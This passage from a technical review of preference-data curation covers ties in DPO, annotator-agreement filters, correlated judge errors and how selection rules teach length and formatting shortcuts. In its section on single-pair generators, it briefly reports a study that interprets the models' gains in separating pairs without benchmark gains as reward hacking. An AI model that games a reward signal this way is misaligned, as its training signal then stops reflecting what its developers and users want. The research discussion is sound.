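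Judges that can declare a tie directly also vary widely in how often they do. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B declared ties in up to 92% of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step, while larger models declared fewer. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 declared ties in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons and often missed ties that people had declared. A rule that drops ties could therefore remove most of a dataset or almost none of it, depending on the judge.

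Ties may also depend on the prompt. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes in which users compared two models' answers, and found that the question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings did. This evidence is indirect, because models with very different ratings can still give equally good answers to one question. But it suggests that dropping ties removes some kinds of prompt more often than others, a covariate shift that neither the Rao–Kupper nor the Davidson model describes.

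### Adding ties to DPO

Standard DPO needs a winner for every pair. If a team picks the winner of each tie at random, the average push on the implicit margin d is −(β/2) tanh(d/2), which moves the margin towards zero. Every implicit margin is zero at the first training step, so ties have no effect on average until training on other pairs has moved the margin between the tied responses away from zero.

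A single randomly labelled tie is not neutral, though. At the first step, it pushes the model towards its arbitrary winner as strongly as a clear pair does, and these pushes cancel only across many ties. Chen and colleagues avoid this by training on the tie itself. Their loss for a tied pair is −log P(tie), with the probability taken from either the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson model. Each tie then pulls its own margin towards zero. The strength of the pull, in units of β, differs between the methods:

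| Implicit margin on a tied pair | Standard DPO, random winner (average) | Davidson loss, ν = 1 | Rao–Kupper loss, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

On clear pairs, the Rao–Kupper loss is −log σ(d − α), the same as a loss with a fixed target margin. Training with this loss on clear pairs alone inflates the gaps, and including ties counteracts that effect.

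Chen and colleagues tested these losses on Chinese–English and French–English translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used a DPO-trained model to find the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each post and treated these pairs as ties, about 15% of the total.

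Adding the tied pairs to standard DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, lowered task scores and kept the models closer to the reference model. Across different values of β, the models trained with ties scored lower at nearly every distance from the reference. The ties therefore did more than strengthen the pull towards the reference model, which a lower β could have offset. Models trained on the same data with the tie-aware losses scored about as well as those trained with standard DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference.

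The implicit margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied translation pairs outside the training data show what the models learned. These are means and standard deviations for β = 0.1:

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Standard DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
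| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The model trained only on clear pairs had margins on tied pairs that averaged close to zero but varied enormously. For most ties, it put the probability that one translation was better at almost 0 or almost 1. Training on clear pairs had led it to strongly prefer one of two translations of nearly equal quality, and which one it preferred was close to arbitrary.

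The training pairs and translation scores both depend on BLEURT, so the tests may overstate how well the method would work with human judgements. Adding ties also doubled the number of translation pairs, and the team ran every experiment with a single random seed. Liu and colleagues likewise reported better results from modelling ties than from a standard Bradley–Terry fit, but language models had labelled their ties. Neither team had a large dataset of ties declared by people.

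### Training a model to be indifferent

More recent work creates ties deliberately, to stop models from rewarding attributes that shouldn't matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this for reward models with a method called Crome. They take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is now relevant, so the reward model should not prefer the longer or better formatted one. The loss on each tie is

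$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. This equals the average loss when a coin flip decides the winner, without the noise of individual flips.

Crome also adds pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one relevant quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also uses neutral pairs, reached 82.5%.

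These totals combine the effects of both kinds of added pair, so comparing versions of Crome gives better evidence about ties. Every version with ties beat the version with only the improved and worsened answers. Ties made from unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of prompts and answers without changing their meaning, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one.

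A tie label can also train the model to ignore differences that matter. If two responses both answer the wrong question, one may still be safer or more grammatical than the other. There is no sign of this harm in the Gemma results, where accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 77.5% to 87.1%, though the other added pairs could have hidden it.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* why ordinary preference data can't replace ties. If an irrelevant attribute, such as length, predicts the winner in the training data, a model trained with DPO learns to rely on it even with unlimited data, because doing so lowers the loss. They add ties in which equally good responses differ in that attribute, choose the winners at random, and train with the standard DPO loss.

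In a simplified linear model, they calculate how far this reduces the weight on irrelevant attributes:

$$\frac{\text{weight with ties}}{\text{weight without ties}} \le \frac{a\,\lambda_0}{a\,\lambda_0+(1-a)\,s^2}$$

Here a is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ₀ measures how much the responses in ordinary pairs differ in the irrelevant attributes, and s² measures the same for ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and λ₀ = s², the weight falls to at most 75% of its former value. If s² is five times λ₀, it falls to at most 37.5%. Ties therefore reduce the weight most when their two responses differ greatly in the irrelevant attributes, and ties between near-duplicates have little effect.

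A test of the method used a language model that recommends hotels. Only price, distance and rating affected a hotel's true quality, but attributes such as lobby size and building age also predicted the preferred hotel during training. Both models below chose correctly about 92% of the time when these correlations held.

| Test condition | Standard DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
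| Correlations suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties made up 70% of the training mixture, far more than a developer would get just by no longer discarding them. The researchers also knew which attributes were irrelevant because they had designed the task. With real preference data, somebody has to decide that two responses are equally good, and any errors in that decision end up in the training data. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* raised the case of a careful judge who shares the mistakes of a careless one. The reply was that ties can't take a model beyond the careful judge's standard, although they can reduce its reliance on features that impress only the careless one.

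### Which ties are worth keeping

The average push on a tie is proportional to tanh(d/2), so it is zero when the model is already indifferent. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose among ties. They train a model on ordinary pairs, calculate its implicit margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

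On a hotel task, selecting 500 ties by margin raised accuracy under reversed correlations to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for selecting them at random. In a second task, the safer response was always the better one, and in training it usually also contained more emojis. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

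This rule conflicts with some filters designed for ordinary pairs. The alignment potential measure of Huang and colleagues subtracts the size of the implicit margin from that of the external margin. A tie with an external margin of 0 and an implicit margin of 5 scores −5, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking. A large implicit margin on an ordinary pair means the model has little left to learn, but on a tie it means the model has learned a preference it shouldn't have. A filter that uses only the two margins can't retain the most useful ties unless it treats ties separately.

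The method needs reliable ties to select from, and a large margin could also mean that the tie label is wrong. In these experiments, the researchers built the ties by changing only irrelevant attributes, so they had little reason to doubt the labels. On natural data, the ties with the largest margins would need checking first.

### Benchmarks that include ties

A test made only of pairs with a clear winner can't show whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences between equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a set of 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rewarded correct answers.

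Suppose a reward model gives "red" 6, "green" 5, "violet" 2 and "brown" 1. It passes the first check but fails the second, because the correct answers' scores span 4 points, while "violet", the lowest of them, beats the incorrect "brown" by only 1. Preferences among correct answers can strongly affect training, because a low β turns small reward gaps into large differences in how often the trained model gives each answer.

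Malik and colleagues listed 21 leading models in 2025, whose scores on these prompts ranged from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall score, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 81.2 on these prompts, so the best model overall was not the best at handling ties.

Researchers sometimes discard ties from their tests as well. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) evaluates judges on RewardBench 2 by asking them to choose the best of four responses, and leaves out the tie prompts because they don't fit that format.

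## Requiring annotators or judges to agree

Some teams keep a preference pair only if several annotators or judges choose the same winner. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, had three people label each pair for a benchmark of text, image, video and audio responses, and discarded 15% of instances because the labels conflicted. *MIRA* (2026), a method for training video generators, applies a similar rule to three automatic scores. A video can be the preferred one in a pair only if at least two scores count in its favor and none counts against it.

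The rule for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, is looser. Three to five annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response over the other, and the developers keep the three ratings that agree most. They drop the pair if those three differ by more than 2 points, because the task may be too subjective or the annotators may have missed something. Keeping only the closest ratings can make annotators seem to agree more than they did. For example, if five annotators give 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2, the three kept ratings are all 2.

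### What unanimity does to the odds

Suppose each of k annotators independently prefers y to y′ with probability p, so the log-odds are Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). All of them choose y with probability p^k, and all choose y′ with probability (1 − p)^k. Among the unanimous pairs,

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p^k}{(1-p)^k} = k\Delta$$

Requiring three annotators to agree turns a 60% preference into a 77% preference. A threshold on a noisy score stretches some reward gaps more than others, but requiring k annotators to agree multiplies every gap by k. Data that fit the Bradley–Terry model therefore still fit it after filtering, and the responses keep their order. In DPO, this changes the ideal model in the same way as dividing β by k, so a team that sets β to 0.1 and requires three annotators to agree is in effect training with a β of about 0.033.

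Requiring unanimity also changes how much weight each pair gets, because a pair is kept with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k. The table covers three annotators and includes majority voting for comparison.

| Annotators who prefer y | Pairs that survive unanimity | y's share of unanimous pairs | y's share of majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 65% |
| 75% | 44% | 96% | 84% |
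| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 97% |

If three annotators must all agree, a pair that splits annotators 90/10 is 2.6 times as likely to survive as one that splits them 60/40. With five annotators, it is 6.7 times as likely. Contested questions therefore lose weight in the data, and the ones that remain look less contested than they are. Majority voting among three annotators keeps every pair, but it also exaggerates preferences, multiplying the log-odds of the preferred response by about 1.5 for close pairs and up to 2 for very lopsided ones.

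### Error or difference

Whether this matters depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose one proof is valid, another has a subtle flaw, and 40% of annotators miss the flaw. The 60% preference for the valid proof then reflects how many annotators noticed the flaw, and a filter that raises it to 77% brings the target closer to the truth. The main drawback is that the training data contain fewer examples of subtle flaws.

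Now suppose that 60% of readers want storage instructions with their answer about freezing rice and 40% want a plain yes. Neither group is mistaken, so the filtered figure of 77% misrepresents what readers want. For two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the ideal DPO model with β = 0.1 would favour the majority's answer by 58 to 1 without the filter and by about 190,000 to 1 with it. Most of the minority's loss comes from the low β, which cuts its answer to under 2% of outputs even without the filter. The filter's effect is easier to see in a reward model, which has no β. If a fifth of annotators consistently hold a different view, their preferred answers win 20% of the comparisons before filtering and 1.5% afterwards.

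As *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out, methods that treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has a single true label. But some disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 cases. We would expect this rate if people picked their lasting favourite 80% of the time. Three people with identical tastes would then be unanimous on only 52% of pairs.

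Other researchers assume that slips are much rarer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) leaves out items with only three annotators because a single dissent might be a wrong click, and cites an estimate that two random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. For three annotators, that ratio corresponds to a slip rate of about 1%. At a slip rate of 20%, two slips would be only four times less likely than one, so even two dissents could easily be mistakes.

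Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. They sorted a sample by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
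|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

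The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings, and a unanimity rule would probably drop the pair.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, length or unclear prompts, and that most reflect individual taste. But their taxonomy has no category for careless annotation, since "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses. They also inferred the causes afterwards from the texts, and because most pairs of responses differ in length or format, finding such a difference doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement.

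*PADMÉ* (2026), a study of models that evaluate AI agents, had three people label each pair and say how sure they were. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.27 on the other pairs. Uncertainty therefore explains part of the disagreement, but annotators still often disagreed when they were all sure of their choices.

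### How reward models treat contested pairs

A reward model trained on contested pairs may still score them as if one response were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2, using the annotators' combined labels. On test pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the two responses' predicted scores differed by an average of 1.57 points. On pairs where annotators had strong but opposite preferences, the average gap was 1.34 points, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called ties.

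They also tested whether a small reward gap could identify strongly contested pairs. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is what random guessing would score. Training on every individual vote, which should in theory move the gaps on contested pairs towards zero, also shrank the gaps on agreed pairs, so the contested pairs still didn't stand out.

Another option is to keep the split as a soft label, which records the share of votes for each response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that they can preserve valid disagreement. Soft labels avoid inflating the log-odds by a factor of k, but with the usual loss, a soft label of two thirds has the same average effect as two votes against one, so they may not solve the problem that Zhang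 and colleagues found.

Their solution is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The best version scored 0.65 at identifying strongly contested pairs in HelpSteer2, but lost about 2 points of accuracy in predicting preferences. Another version kept its accuracy but scored only 0.58 on HelpSteer2 and 0.62 on MultiPref. The method is a real improvement but still far from reliable.

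Language-model judges also miss disagreement among annotators. With a widely used judging prompt, a judge declared a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed on and 76% of those they strongly disagreed on. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If other judges have the same tendency, a rule that requires them to agree would keep these pairs and treat a disputed policy as settled.

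### When judges are wrong together

The factor of k assumes that annotators or judges make independent choices. If they always choose alike, the filter removes nothing and corrects nothing.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used three language-model judges to compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. The judges matched human preferences 76%, 81% and 76% of the time individually, and 83% of the time when they were unanimous. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have matched about 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall probably comes from mistakes in the human labels, which count as errors for all three judges at once.

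The team then asked four people to judge 50 pairs that the filter had kept and 50 that it had discarded. At least three of the four agreed on a winner for 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. The filter favours clearer cases, but more than a third of the pairs it kept had no human consensus. Where people agreed, the judges' label matched the human choice in 24 of 31 kept pairs and 11 of 19 discarded pairs. These samples are too small to be sure that the kept labels were more accurate.

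Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors more directly. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The errors of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, keeping only the pairs they agree on cuts the error rate to about 5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.8% when their errors are independent.

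Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors less correlated. Among the leading models, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so similar ability may matter more than a shared company. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

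Two judges can share a bias, such as favouring whichever response comes first, or overlook the same kind of mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected a wrong majority verdict in 104 of 319 cases. When they trained small DPO models on data that had passed a consensus filter but contained shared errors, the models separated held-out chosen and rejected responses by smaller margins. Changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

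Human annotators may also share errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Checks for agreement would not detect such a shift. They propose ways to test this but have no measurements yet.

### Agreement with a trained reward model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied an agreement rule to a pool of 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. They first trained a "gold" reward model on pairs that people had checked, often with search engines and other tools. They trained a second reward model on pairs labelled by language models that were given similar human-labelled pairs as examples. One of their filters kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the gold model and with either the second model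 or a group of language-model judges. They also tried reversing the labels of pairs that failed the filtering and adding those pairs back.

To test the filter, people judged samples of the kept and the reversed pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label.

| Models used as the filter | Kept pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
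| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Second model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold and second models | 86% | 92% |

Requiring the two older models to agree was no better than using the larger one alone, which suggests they made many of the same mistakes. The newer models gained from agreement, but only by 2 to 4 points over the gold model. Most of the advantage came from training the gold model on carefully checked labels.

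An ablation on an early version of the data also suggests that the human labels improved the filtering. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the unfiltered pairs averaged 72.2 across the benchmarks. Filtering with language models and a reward model, without human guidance, raised the average to 74.2. Filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. In a separate test, human checking added 3.2 points when annotators had tools and detailed guidelines, but only 0.4 when they had just the conversation and the two responses.

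The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding the reversed pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6.

Like a signed-margin filter, this rule keeps only the pairs whose labels match the filtering models' preferences. Reversing the dropped labels makes them match as well, so the procedure nearly relabels the whole pool with those models' preferences. This is useful when the old labels are careless, but it also removes any real disagreement. On the RewardBench 2 prompts with several correct answers, the model trained on 26 million pairs did worse than some models with lower overall scores. The removal of disagreement may be one reason, although the models that beat it were also much larger.

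### Keeping only the disagreements

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule. They want reward models that reflect the preferences of people in a particular country, and they assume that a general reward model already covers what most people share. So they keep a pair only if the general model gives the recorded winner a probability below a threshold τ. At τ = 0.5, they keep only pairs where the general model scores the recorded loser higher.

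The method was tested on ratings of chatbot answers by people from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Australia. The two global models, OpenAssistant and Tülu 3, are also the starting points for further training. "Contradicting pairs" are test pairs on which the raters and the global model disagree.

| Training | OpenAssistant: all test pairs | OpenAssistant: contradicting pairs | Tülu 3: all test pairs |
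|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtered pairs | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

The filter alone made both models worse than guessing. Oh and colleagues suggest that it may destabilise training, but the odds rule predicts a similar result even when training is stable. If 90% of people in the country share the global model's preference on a question, a filter with τ = 0.5 keeps only the records of the other 10%. The reward model therefore learns to contradict the global model, even on questions where almost everyone agrees with it.

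The weighting works against this. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w = \min\left(1,\; e^{(r_w - r_l)/T}\right)$$

where r_w and r_l are the global model's rewards for the recorded winner and loser, and T is a temperature. A record that contradicts the global model by a gap of g counts for only e^(−g/T). With T = 1 and no filter, this adds g to the log-odds in favour of the global model's choice, so training fits the sum of the country's reward and the global one. This explains why weighting alone did so poorly on the contradicting pairs.

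The tuned version sets τ to 0.7. When the global model gives both responses a probability between 30% and 70%, the filter keeps the pair whichever response won. When the model favors one response more strongly, the filter keeps the pair only if the other response won, and at T = 1 gives it a weight below 0.43. The method therefore concentrates on questions where the global model has no strong preference.

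With OpenAssistant, the tuned method beat training on all of a country's pairs by 1.3 points while using about 58% of the data. Training on a random selection of the same size, with the same weights, did about 3 points worse than training on the filtered selection, so the choice of pairs matters. However, the researchers compared nine thresholds on the same test pairs, which probably inflates the best threshold's score. With the stronger Tülu 3 model, training on the filtered and weighted pairs did slightly worse than no further training.

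The results on survey questions were better. In four countries where the method had already done well in the first test, the average similarity between the model's rewards and people's actual answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7, although it fell slightly in Australia.

Each rating comes from one person, so a rating that contradicts the global model could reflect a personal taste or a slip rather than a view common in the rater's country. The most extreme examples in the data include an answer about cheesecake that ends in stray program code. If several people from the same country rated each pair, a developer could require them to agree with one another before checking whether they disagree with the global model.

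## How selection rules teach length, format and other surface features

A filtering rule aimed at quality can also teach a model to prefer long answers, bullet points or bold text. This happens when a surface feature appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Rewarding the feature then lowers the training loss, even if readers don't care about it. A judge that vetoes wins by answers without bullet points creates this imbalance directly, but a rule that doesn't mention format can also create one.

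### Guessing the winner from one feature

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well a single feature predicts the label. They take a feature f that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points, and guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one. If both responses have it or neither does, they guess at random. The expected share of correct guesses is

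$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P(\text{only the chosen response has } f) + \tfrac12 P(\text{both or neither have } f)$$

An accuracy of ½ means that the feature carries no information about the winner. If the accuracy is below ½, they reverse the guess.

Now suppose that one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If they use the feature at rates p_c and p_r, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

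Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullets 80% of the time, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them 30% of the time. Only the chosen response then has bullets in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Picking the bulleted response in these pairs and guessing at random in the other 38% gives an accuracy of 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. When only one response has bullets, it is the chosen one 90% of the time. If the two models differed in nothing else, a Bradley–Terry fit would add 2.2 to the reward of a bulleted response, about three times the bonus from the veto.

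Curci and colleagues derive the formula for responses that two models write independently, but it holds for any set of pairs. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals p_c − p_r, the feature's rate among chosen responses minus its rate among rejected ones. A team can therefore check any filtered dataset by counting how often a feature appears in each group.

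Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, because the two models determine the rates. A larger dataset has the same expected imbalance and makes that imbalance easier to learn.

Biases within particular domains can also be much stronger than the overall figure indicates. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its chat answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. If half the prompts are maths problems, both models use headings half the time, and the overall accuracy is 50%, even though it is 90% within each domain. A language model can easily tell a maths problem from a chat, so it can learn a different shortcut for each.

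Drawing responses from a pool of generators removes the bias toward a surface feature if that feature ends up equally common among chosen and rejected responses. This happens when the judge selects only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality within the pool. This balance must also hold within each domain, or the model can still learn the feature as a shortcut there. If the stronger models in the pool also write longer answers, length will still predict which response is chosen, however many models the pool contains.

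Even when a feature is balanced on average, differences in it may correlate with differences in real quality from pair to pair, and the model may then rely on the feature as well as on quality. Moya and colleagues describe this second route in their analysis of DPO and call it leakage. Single-feature accuracy can miss leakage because it measures only the average imbalance.

### Training on a single pair of generators

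Curci and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed pair using the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In the original data, many models wrote the responses and a judge model ranked them. The team kept the prompts but had one larger and one smaller model from the same family answer them, and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained OLMo 2 1B and several other models on the new preference pairs. The table gives the change in average benchmark score in percentage points, with a separate column for four other models that the team trained on all five generator pairs.

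| Training data | Chosen response is longer | OLMo 2 1B | Average of four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | 55% | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.5 | +0.5 |

OLMo 2 1B gained 4.80 points when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 on average when trained on the five single-pair datasets. Each of the other four models also did better with the original data than its average across the single-pair datasets, though only narrowly for Mistral 7B.

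Length can't explain the whole difference. The OLMo 2 generator pairs have almost no length imbalance, yet training OLMo 2 on them brought no benefit. The team also used a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-probability ratio by the response's length, which reduces the incentive to write more.

During training, reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, was about 27% higher on single-pair data. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, because the models got better at separating the pairs without doing better on benchmarks. But the two kinds of data also differ in label noise, and cleaner labels would raise reward accuracy too. Always choosing a 32-billion-parameter model's response over a 0.6-billion-parameter model's probably produces fewer wrong labels than having a judge rank responses from similar models.

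A test of formatting gives more direct evidence that a shortcut was available. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed results, but not length. They then trained a logistic regression on these features to tell chosen from rejected answers. The probability that it scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one was 83% for one generator pair and 100% for another. If the task had required these features, good and bad answers should both have contained them. The test doesn't show that the DPO models used the shortcut. The team considered it impractical to remove the features one by one, because they vary too much across domains.

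The researchers tried adding more generators instead. Nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, wrote the responses, and the chosen response in each pair always came from the higher-tier model.

| Trained model | Average single pair | Nine generators | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
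| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For three of the four models, this closed 16% to 39% of the gap to the original data. The gains were mostly in following instructions. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval, which tests that skill, but lost 3.1 points on GSM8K.

The formula suggests one reason the repair was only partial. Top-tier responses are never rejected and bottom-tier responses are never chosen, so only the middle tier appears on both sides. If the three combinations of tiers are equally common, a feature's accuracy is roughly ½ + ⅓|p_top − p_bottom|, which is still well above ½ when the feature is much more common in one of those tiers than in the other. A judge that compares individual responses could put responses from every model on both sides.

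### The case for a single pair

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports much better results from the same design. Its main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. It reached 63.0 when trained instead on the official Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o ranked responses from larger models. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language-model judge that might reward style, but the two datasets give about the same average without it.

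GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on them gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. GPT-4o's labels favor the smaller model's response in about a fifth of pairs, so training on them should put less weight on features that merely identify the larger model. If those features had hurt results much, GPT-4o's labels should have improved the average, unless GPT-4o has similar biases.

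The same paper also shows how strongly DPO can respond to a surface feature. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The researchers deliberately made headings the measure of quality, but the DPO loss treats accidental differences the same way.

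The two studies are most comparable in their experiments on OLMo 2. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained the 7-billion-parameter version on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B to prompts from OLMo 2's preference data. This raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when using the original responses. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version and did not test that pair of Qwen models. The two Qwen models may simply write in similar styles, but neither study reports the single-feature accuracies that would show whether they do.

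The training settings also differ. On single-pair data, Curci and colleagues found that higher learning rates often damaged the models, so they also tried rates as low as 10⁻⁸. They see this sensitivity as further evidence of a problem with the data. But a model may hardly change in 1,000 steps at such a low rate, which could help explain why so many of the averages are close to zero.

The strength of the generators may also matter. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse, perhaps because DPO lowered the probability of rejected responses that were better than the model's own. The Gemma 2 pair could have had the same problem, since its rejected responses came from a 9-billion-parameter model and most of the trained models were much smaller.

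*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the difference in ability between two generators from the difference in quality within a pair of responses. A rule based on model size guarantees only the first. The quality difference can vary greatly between pairs from the same generators, and in some pairs the only consistent difference may be style.

### Length

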